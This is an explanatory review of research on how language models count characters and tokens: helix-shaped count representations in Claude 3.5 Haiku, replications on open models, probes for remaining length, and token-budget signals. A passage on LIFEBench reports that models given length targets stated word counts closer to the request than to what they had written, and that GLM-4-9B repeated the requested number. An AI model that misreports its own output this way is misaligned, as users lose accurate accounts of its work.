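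Attention heads estimate the character count by multiplying a rough count of the tokens since the last line break by an average token length, then applying a correction. Five heads in the first layer together predict the character count with an R² of 0.93. Heads in the second layer refine this estimate, and eleven heads across the two layers together reach an R² of 0.97.

### A curve in six dimensions

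A linear probe after layer 1 (counting from 0) recovers the running count with an R² of 0.985, even though the vectors for successive counts lie along a curve rather than a straight line. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the layer-2 vectors at each count from 1 to 150 and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Six directions account for 95% of the variance among the averages. The curve twists through these six dimensions, and in the first three it resembles a helix, like the curve of GPT-2's position vectors.

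Gurnee and colleagues first noticed this structure through the features of a learned dictionary, which describes each vector as a combination of a few features out of ten million. Ten features in the dictionary respond to ranges of the character count. At "called", where the count is 42, two of them were active, one for about 35 to 55 characters and the other for about 45 to 65. Neighbouring ranges overlap, so the relative strengths of two or three features indicate a count between their peaks. The ten features alone reproduce the curve closely.

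To test whether the model uses the curve, Gurnee and colleagues removed the curve's main directions from an early layer. This strongly affected the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break. In the aluminum example, they also subtracted the average vector for 42 characters and added the average for a different count, at the last two tokens in three early layers. Changing only the six main directions was enough to change whether the model broke the line. Dai and Fan's clamp on the count of list items, which changed a single direction, had no such effect.

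### Why a curve separates counts better than a line

Suppose a model has to represent 150 character counts as vectors no longer than 1. On a straight line from −1 to 1, neighbouring counts are 0.013 apart. Around a circle of radius 1, they are 0.042 apart, about three times as far. The model could add a second circle in two further dimensions, on which the counts go round five times. With both circles scaled down to keep the total length at 1, neighbours are 0.15 apart, eleven times as far as on the line. If the noise in the vectors stays the same, the model confuses neighbouring counts less often when they are farther apart.

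Arranging the counts in full circles puts count 150 next to count 1, but a steady drift in one more direction, as in a helix, keeps the two apart. Placing the counts along a longer straight line would help less, because layer normalization rescales the vectors and the whole line then covers at most half a turn. Giving every count its own direction would separate them all but require 150 dimensions.

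The disadvantage of a tightly curved path is that the similarity between two counts no longer falls steadily as they get further apart. In the example with two circles, the cosine is about −0.1 for counts 15 apart and 0.65 for counts 30 apart. Haiku's vectors show a weaker version of this pattern, which Gurnee and colleagues call ringing. The cosine is high for neighbouring counts, negative for counts further apart, and positive again for counts still further apart.

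To explain the ringing, they started from an ideal arrangement in 150 dimensions, in which each count is similar to its neighbours and unrelated to all others. The best five-dimensional approximation of this arrangement has the same ripples. Ringing is therefore expected when a model fits many distinct values into a few dimensions.

### Estimating the distance to the end of the line

Haiku stores the width of earlier lines at the line-break tokens, again along a curve. Some attention heads estimate how much room is left by comparing the running count at the current token with the width stored at the previous break. In the residual stream, the cosine between the directions for a count and a width is highest when the two numbers are equal, but it reaches only about 0.25. After the head applies its query and key matrices, the highest cosine is close to 1 and occurs when the count is slightly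 below the width.

The matrices in effect rotate one curve along the other. On a single circle with 2.4° per character, for example, a head could rotate the count vector forward by 24°, or ten characters. A count of 40 would then match a width of 50, and a count of 90 would match a width of 100, so the same head would work for lines of any width.

A single number per count wouldn't allow this. Multiplying a count of 42 by a width of 50 gives 2,100, and multiplying it by a width of 60 gives 2,520, even though the wider line has more room left. Two numbers per count would be enough to compute the difference between count and width, as in Kazemnejad and colleagues' construction for token distances. But a score based on that difference would keep rising or falling with the distance, whereas a rotated curve lets a head respond most strongly at a particular distance.

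A single head still leaves some distances ambiguous. For example, one of Haiku's heads has similar outputs when 5 and when 17 characters remain. The outputs of two other heads in the same layer vary most at other distances, and the sum of all three separates the whole range. Two directions account for 92% of the variance in the resulting estimates, and changing the estimate within the plane they span altered the model's prediction of a line break in the aluminum example.

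### Comparing the distance with the next word

At about 90% of the network's depth, the vectors contain both the number of characters left on the line and the length of the next token, in nearly perpendicular directions. A flat boundary can therefore separate the cases where the next word fits from those where it doesn't. When 8 characters are left and "aluminum" needs 9, the case falls on the line-break side of the boundary.

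Gurnee and colleagues tested this boundary on real text and obtained an AUC of 0.91. This means that, 91% of the time, a randomly chosen place where the line should break scores higher than one where it shouldn't. Some errors come from the model's wrong predictions of the next word.

When deciding whether to break a line, Haiku seems to rely mainly on the length of its most likely next word. Ideally, a model would consider every possible next word and give the line break the probability of all those too long to fit. Gurnee and colleagues compared Haiku's predictions at the end of a line with its predictions for the same text without line breaks, and the differences didn't fit this method.

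### Strings that disrupt the count

Some of the heads that find the previous line break also respond to "@@", a delimiter in listings of code changes, where a character count may have to start somewhere other than the line break. When Gurnee and colleagues inserted "@@" into the aluminum example without changing the line's length, these heads divided their attention between the previous line break and the "@@", and the model no longer predicted the next line break correctly.

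They then tried 180 different pairs of characters in the same places. Most lowered the probability of a line break only moderately from its original 0.79. A few, including ">>" and "}}", lowered it much more, and most of these also come from code. Pairs that drew more attention away from the previous line break tended to lower the probability more. A counter that only added up characters would not depend on which characters they were.

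### How exact is the count?

Gurnee and colleagues also trained a probe that chooses among the 150 possible counts. Its typical error after layer 1 was 5 characters. If the errors are normally distributed around zero, the estimate rounds to the right number about 8% of the time. Each feature also covers a wider range at higher counts, which suggests the count is less precise towards the end of a long line, where precision matters most.

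Such errors often don't change the line-breaking decision. In the version with "tin", the word fits at any estimated count up to 46, so an estimate four characters too high still gives the right decision. In the version with "aluminum", an estimate of 41 instead of 42 would make the word seem to fit. With a typical error of 5 characters, the estimate would be 41 or lower almost half the time.

Haiku nevertheless gave the line break a probability of 0.79. One successful example is weak evidence of precision, but the probes also respond to narrower ranges of counts with each layer from 0 to 3. The estimate the model finally uses is therefore probably more accurate than its estimate after layer 1.

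### Tests on open models

*Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (Sinii and Balagansky, 2026) repeats parts of the study on open-weight models. An earlier draft, Sinii's *Reproduction of the Anthropic's Counting Manifold* (2026), has placeholder text instead of findings, so it doesn't count as a second replication.

They wrapped 1,000 documents at 150 characters and fitted a linear probe for the running count at each layer. The typical errors in the table follow from R² if the counts are evenly spread over the line:

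| Model | Breaks predicted | Best layer | R² | Typical error (characters) | Variance in three directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 77.9% | 11 | 0.868 | 16 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 5 | 0.852 | 17 | 95.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | – | 5 | 0.791 | 20 | 97.1% |
| Pythia 160M | 36.1% | 3 | 0.744 | 22 | 95.4% |
| Pythia 410M | 63.8% | 6 | 0.724 | 23 | 97.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 64–75% | 18 | 0.491 | 31 | 98.2% |
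| GPT-2 | 12–20% | 6 | 0.363 | 35 | 78.8% |

(The ranges for Gemma 3 and GPT-2 cover several model sizes.)

Unlike in Haiku, the count was never most readable in the first two layers of the models in the replication. Three directions were enough to describe the curve in most of these models, compared with six in Haiku. Part of the difference could come from the data, since Gurnee and colleagues mixed many line widths while the replication used only one.

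Models whose character count is easier to read don't always predict line breaks better. The smaller of the two Pythia models has the higher R² but predicts far fewer breaks. Size doesn't explain the differences either, because the largest GPT-2 model predicts 19.7% of the breaks, far fewer than the much smaller Pythia 410M. Sinii and Balagansky suspect that the training data matter more. They measure accuracy only where a break belongs, so a model that predicted a break after every word would score 100%.

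The probes also don't show that these models add up the lengths of individual tokens. If token lengths average 4.5 characters with a standard deviation of 2.5, a readout based only on the number of tokens since the last break would have an R² of about 0.94 on these lines, higher than any result in the table.

In the three models with the highest R², Sinii and Balagansky found that the curve completes one turn in about 155 characters, close to the line width of 150. Because all their lines had the same width, the result doesn't show whether the curve would turn at a different rate on shorter or longer lines.

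### Similar curves for other quantities

Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, found closely related geometry in Llama 3.1 70B. Two of the three also worked on the original study, so the confirmation isn't fully independent. The model read several random strings of equal length, and three attention heads compared its position in the current string with the length stored at the end of an earlier one. The positions and lengths lay on matching curves and showed the same ringing.

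To test whether the model uses the stored length, researchers took texts with strings of 30 to 50 characters and replaced the vectors at the closing marks with vectors from texts with strings of 10 to 24 characters. The model then predicted that the next string would end near the shorter length.

The geometry carries over less well to other ordered quantities. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (Bassi and Tomar, 2026) studied two Gemma 2 models and Qwen3-4B. The average vectors for bracket depth and table column lay mostly along one direction. Those for indentation needed two or three directions, and those for the size of written numbers needed four or five and showed no clear order.

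Even the result for brackets is weak evidence of counting. In the smaller Gemma model, nesting depth 0 had its own direction, but the vectors for depths 2 to 10 were nearly identical. Probes for the exact depth were right only 53% to 57% of the time on new examples.

### Removing and retraining the helix

Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, tested whether Llama 3.1 8B uses its curve. They wrapped text at widths of up to 300 characters and recorded where the model first predicted a break in each line. The model missed the correct place by 13.5 characters on average, and by 32.9 when it had seen only one to three earlier lines.

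The model broke the line too early in 33.9% of cases. It read text that was already wrapped, so it could never break a line too late, and the early breaks therefore don't show a bias towards short lines. Some of them were 40 to 100 characters early, which raised the average error considerably.

At layer 5, three directions accounted for 96.8% of the variance among the average vectors for each count, and the curve again resembled a helix. When Todd and colleagues removed these directions, the average error at a width of 150 rose from 7.6 to 22.5 characters. Removing three random directions had almost no effect, so the model depends on these three in particular.

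The evidence for the exact shape is weaker. Removing the three directions of a fitted ideal helix, two for the rotation and one for the steady rise, did little harm at widths up to 150. The helix explained 69% of the variance for counts from 20 to 150, but only 18% for counts from 20 to 300, because the real curve doesn't make a second turn.

Todd and colleagues then trained small additions to the model's weights that moved the vectors towards an ideal shape, without training on correct line breaks. The average errors were:

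| Training target | Error (characters) |
|---|---|
| No training | 13.5 |
| Ideal helix | 7.3 |
| Count as a single number | 7.9 |
| Evenly spaced points on a line | 8.4 |
| Ideal helix in random directions | 10.6 |
| Ordinary next-token prediction | 4.6 |

Training the model to represent the count more clearly improved its line breaking, but representing the count as a helix worked only slightly better than representing it as a single number. Even a helix in random directions produced almost half of the improvement. When the researchers copied only the trained model's helix coordinates into the original model, the error fell only from 13.5 to 12.9. Most of the improvement must therefore come from changes outside the three directions they trained.

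## Do models know how many tokens they have written and how many remain?

When a user asks for 500 words or a developer sets a limit of 4,000 tokens, a language model has to track how many tokens it has written and how many remain. It can attend to the text it has already written, but it can only forecast the number remaining, because that depends on tokens it has not chosen yet. Most chat models choose tokens partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to an answer of 150 tokens or one of 250.

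### Tokens written so far

A model can work out how many tokens it has written from its current position if it can also identify where its answer began. If the prompt has 400 tokens, the answer starts at index 401, and at index 650 the model has written 250 tokens. Chat prompts end with a marker that opens the model's turn. The model could measure its distance from this marker, just as it can use a start token to find its index, and the count would also lose precision in long texts. A rough count of elapsed tokens would not be surprising, since probes can recover an approximate index and Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the number of characters since a line break.

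In *LARFT*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026) looked for both counts in Qwen2.5 7B, which has 28 layers. They ran 100 prompts that asked for 128 to 512 words, in English or Chinese, and saved the vectors at the first and last tokens of each answer. For each layer, they fitted a linear probe to predict the answer's final length in words (or characters, for Chinese). At the last token, the predictions correlated strongly with the true length from layer 2 onwards. At the first token, the correlation was negligible in the early layers and rose sharply around layer 10.

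Researchers have concluded from a probe at the last token that the model keeps a running count of its output, encoded from layer 2. It is plausible that such an early layer encodes length, because attention over positions is enough to give a rough estimate. But a probe at the last token tests only the final total. A running count would also have to be readable partway through an answer, using the same probe at every position.

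Correlation is also a weak measure of precision. It stays the same if every prediction is off by the same amount or the same factor, so a probe that always predicted half the true length would have a perfect correlation. Like R², it can also be high despite large errors. If the answers were equally often 128, 256 and 512 words long, a correlation of 0.95 would correspond to a typical error of about 50 words, and one of 0.99 to about 23 words.

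Zhang, Du and colleagues interpret the result at the first token as planning. However, every prompt states the target length and the answers roughly follow it, so their probe could succeed by reading the requested number, even though it predicts the actual length rather than the target. The same problem affects their finding that the correlation was highest in the model they had trained to meet length targets, because that model's answers are closer to the requested length and therefore easier to predict from it.

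### Training a model to count its own answers

The training method, also called LARFT, combines two exercises. In the first, the model writes four answers to a prompt with a length target and receives a reward for each:

reward = max(0, 1 − |actual length − target| / target).

An answer of 400 words to a request for 500 scores 0.8. Reinforcement learning then makes higher-scoring answers more likely. In the second exercise, a program follows each answer with an instruction to count its words and trains the model to reply with the true number, here 400. Even an answer that missed its target length can therefore provide a correct example of counting. The counting exercise has the most weight at the start of training and falls to zero weight by the end.

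The table gives the average deviation from the target on LIFEBench, a test of length instructions, for targets below 4,000 words:

| Model | Before training | Length reward only | LARFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 38.8% | 30.7% | 20.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.0% | 17.2% | 10.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 44.7% | 22.3% | 18.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.1% | 19.7% | 12.7% |

Training on the counting exercise alone barely changed how well the models met their length targets. On LIFEBench's 100-point score, Qwen2.5 3B went from 46.0 to 46.8 and Llama 3.2 3B from 40.9 to 40.7. When the researchers added the length reward afterwards, the models scored 3.9 points higher on average than with the reward alone, and doing both exercises together added another 3.0 points.

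Practice in counting helps a model learn to control the length of its output, but it isn't enough by itself. It is less clear whether the practice helps by giving the model a better internal count. The model's outputs quickly became less diverse when it was trained with the reward alone. LARFT kept them more diverse, and that diversity could by itself improve reinforcement learning.

In the paper's results, Llama 3.1 8B fell from 82.5% to 74.5% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and it fell about as far with the length reward alone. The paper still describes the effect on other abilities as negligible, with a largest drop of 2.0 points on three general tests.

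### Forecasting the tokens that remain

*How Much is Left?* concerns the second number. The researchers trained two linear probes on the vectors of Llama 3.1 8B, Olmo 3 7B and Mistral 7B. One reads the last token of the prompt and predicts the total length of the answer. Subtracting one for every token written turns this prediction into a countdown. The other probe reads the vector at each token of the answer and predicts how many tokens are left. The comparison also includes a constant guess, the median number of remaining tokens in the test data. The average errors for Llama, in tokens, were:

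| Task | Constant guess | Countdown from the prompt | Probe at every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count down from *n* to 0 | 117.8 | 4.8 | 4.4 |
| Count up from 0 to *n* | 117.8 | 29.8 | 34.4 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 70.2 | 44.0 | 36.6 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 151.2 | 123.3 | 109.9 |
| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) | 172.5 | 123.3 | 123.6 |
| OpenThoughts (long reasoning) | 187.8 | 129.1 | 131.5 |
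| TriviaQA (short facts) | 61.1 | 60.9 | 50.1 |

The probe applied at every token beat the constant guess in all 20 combinations of model and task across the three models. It beat the countdown by more than a token in 13 combinations and lost to it by more than a token in five.

None of these estimates is close to exact. In the two counting tasks, *n* is between 0 and 300 and the prompt fully determines the length of the answer, yet Llama's average error is 4.4 tokens even in the easier task. If the errors are normally distributed around zero, only about 7% of the predictions round to the right number.

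The large difference between the two counting tasks suggests that the probe relies on the latest number the model has written. When the model counts down, that number shows how much is left. When it counts up, the remaining length depends on the difference between *n* and that number. A probe trained on counting down had an average error of 184 tokens on counting up, worse than the constant guess. Treating the latest number as the amount left would give an average error of about 200 tokens on that task (each number takes about two tokens). The low error on counting down is therefore poor evidence of an internal countdown.

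On ordinary questions, some error in predicting an answer's length is unavoidable because answers to the same prompt vary. When the researchers sampled ten answers to each GSM8K prompt, the length of a typical answer differed from the median of the other nine by 35 tokens. A probe on Llama's vectors at the end of the prompt had an average error of 42 tokens, compared with 59 for a constant guess and 50.5 for a formula based on the prompt's length and wording. The vectors therefore contain a fairly good forecast of the answer's length before the answer begins.

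It is harder to judge whether the forecast improves as the model writes, because the countdown is a weak baseline. Suppose the countdown starts at 200 tokens, but answers to such prompts are equally likely to have any length from 100 to 300. If the model is still writing after 250 tokens, the countdown gives 0, although the median number remaining is 25. A probe could beat the countdown by combining the first forecast with the number of tokens written, without any information about how the argument is progressing.

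Shuffling the correct values within each answer raised the probe's error on GSM8K from 34.5 to 67.6 tokens, so the probe tracks progress through an answer as well as its overall length. In Qwen3-4B, the error dropped mostly across the middle third of the layers. The contrast between layers 2 and 10 in Qwen2.5 7B similarly suggests that forecasting length takes more processing than measuring the length of existing text.

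The results cover only answers that ended within 1,024 tokens. For Llama, this excludes about 15% of the answers on MATH and more than 30% on OpenThoughts, so the study can't determine whether a model detects that it is about to exceed a limit.

### Transfer between tasks

Probes that had found a general representation of remaining length should also work on tasks they weren't trained on. Probes trained on ordinary questions beat the constant guess in 29 of 44 tests on other datasets, including 10 of 18 tests on the counting tasks. Probes trained on the counting tasks did not beat it in any of 22 tests on ordinary questions. For example, the Llama probe trained on counting up had an average error of 229 tokens on MMLU-Pro, compared with 172 for the constant guess.

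This fits the idea that the probes for counting tasks read the numbers in the text. However, the constant guess is calculated from the test data, while a transferred probe has no information about typical lengths in that data. Its predictions could rise and fall with the true values and still be less accurate than the constant guess because they are all too high or too low.

### A jump at "Wait"

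Reasoning models often begin to correct themselves with the word "Wait", and the predicted number of remaining tokens rose when they wrote it. The experiment used Qwen3-4B on GSM8K because the larger models rarely made errors there to correct. "Wait" occurred 55 times in 1,287 answers. The prediction rose by an average of 72.8 tokens at "Wait", the largest average increase among 7,938 types of token, and fell by an average of 0.7 at comparable tokens in other answers.

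The forecast may rise at "Wait" because the model has just found a mistake and so has more to write, or simply because the probe has learned that "Wait" tends to come long before the end. The experiment can't separate these explanations because the comparison tokens were other words.

All 55 cases also come from answers where the probe's predictions were relatively poor. In one example, chosen for illustration, the probe predicted 55, 6, 20, 7, 39 and 71 remaining tokens over the six tokens before "Wait", while the true number fell by one each time. The prediction then rose to 277, when 802 tokens were left. An internal counter that went down by one with each token would not produce this sequence.

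### Steering the length

The researchers also added the probe's direction to Llama's vectors while it answered GSM8K questions. At layer 24, pushing towards fewer remaining tokens shortened the average answer from 227 to 155 tokens, and pushing the other way lengthened it to 283. These are the largest shifts within a range of strengths that the researchers chose after trying several at three layers. The effect was erratic at the other layers. At layer 8, a moderate push towards longer answers made them shorter, and at layer 16 the same push made 67% of the answers reach the 1,024-token limit.

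The direction can therefore change the length of an answer, but this doesn't show that the model normally uses it to decide when to stop. The experiment didn't include a comparison with random directions, which might also make answers longer or shorter. Removing the model's own activity along this direction would better test whether the model uses the forecast.

### How closely answers meet a length target

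*LIFEBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 models on tasks such as writing summaries, stories and answers to questions, with ten target lengths from 16 to 8,192 words. When the instruction asked for an exact length, OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini came closest, missing by 13% on average. Eighteen of the others missed by 19% to 40%, including GPT-4o at 31%, and Llama 3.1 8B missed by 70%. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

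The models did much better when the target was only an upper limit, but a model can meet an upper limit without counting by writing a short answer. Failures at the longest targets aren't always counting errors. When the target was 8,192 words, more than 10% of the answers on average stopped early, refused the task or avoided it in some other way.

In a more direct test, each model had to write a word count after its answer. In the examples Zhang, Zhou and colleagues highlight, models given short targets wrote more words than requested but reported fewer than they had written. With long targets, they wrote too few words and reported more than they had written. The reported counts were therefore closer to the request than the actual lengths were. GLM-4-9B reported the requested number even when its answer had a different length, so a model can simply repeat the requested number as its count.

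A model can also check the length of its answer by counting in its reasoning. In a case study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet drafted an answer in its reasoning, counted the words and revised the draft. This helped somewhat with short targets but failed with long ones. The method relies on written notes, much like numbering the items of a list, so its success is weak evidence of an internal count.

*Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?* (2026) reports that as three small models wrote longer texts, they made larger errors both in estimating the length of their output and in meeting a target length. Both errors would tend to grow in longer texts anyway, so the shared trend is weak evidence that one causes the other. Llama 3.1 8B offers a better comparison, because it estimated words more accurately than tokens and also followed word limits better than token limits. If a model had an accurate token counter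 and could report from it, it should do better with tokens than with words.

Even an exact token count would not give an exact word count. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026) compares ten tokenizers and finds the common rule of 0.75 words per token too simple, because the ratio varies with the tokenizer and the type of text. Scores on LIFEBench therefore aren't comparable with those on LIFEBench-token, a version in *Length Value Model* (2026) that sets the same targets in each model's own tokens.

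*BeLLMan* (2025) tested models on writing summaries of 100 to 1,000 words, and larger models generally came closer to the requested length than smaller ones of the same family.

### Telling the model its remaining budget

Developers can have a program count the tokens and write the result into the text instead of relying on the model's own estimate. *BudgetThinker* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) divides a token budget into eight equal parts and inserts a different control token for each part. With a budget of 2,000 tokens, the model receives a signal every 250 tokens. The same eight control tokens work for any budget because they represent fractions of it.

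The researchers first trained models on examples with these tokens, then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers that make good use of the token budget. The penalty for exceeding the budget is 16 times the penalty for falling short by the same amount. After training, a model with 1.5 billion parameters finished within 2,000 tokens on 79.8% of the problems in a math test and within 4,000 tokens on 95.4%.

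The version with eight signals gave better results than the same training without any. It also did better than versions with a signal every 50 or 250 tokens. A signal every 50 tokens gives a more precise count, so the benefit doesn't depend only on how precisely the model knows its position. The 50-token version may have done worse because the model had to learn up to 200 different control tokens.

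Anthropic gives some of its models similar signals. According to the *Context windows* page of its developer documentation, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 receive their total token budget at the start of a conversation and an update after each tool call, such as 35,000 tokens used and 165,000 remaining. The page contrasts this with "guessing how many tokens remain".

Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a newer feature for models including Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, but not Sonnet 5. The developer sets a token budget for a whole task, and Anthropic's server inserts a countdown that the model can read as it works. In the documentation's example, the model starts with a budget of 100,000 tokens and writes 5,000, leaving 95,000. It then reads a tool result of 2,800 tokens and writes 4,000 more, leaving 88,200. The budget is advisory, and a separate setting cuts off the output at a fixed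 limit.

With such a countdown, a model only has to read a number and adjust its work, so finishing on time is not evidence of an internal counter. Using a countdown doesn't show that the model lacks a counter either, because the developer chooses the budget and the model couldn't work out its size by counting tokens. On long tasks, even the number of tokens already used may be missing from the model's input. Some programs replace earlier messages with a summary to save space, and the position of the latest token then no longer reflects all the work done. If the developer's program makes the summary, Anthropic's server can't recover the total either, so the program has to send the remaining budget.

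A false countdown would better show whether a model also uses its own estimate. If a program reported 50,000 tokens left when only 5,000 remained, a model that relied only on the countdown would carry on at the same pace, while one that also used its own estimate might start to finish early.
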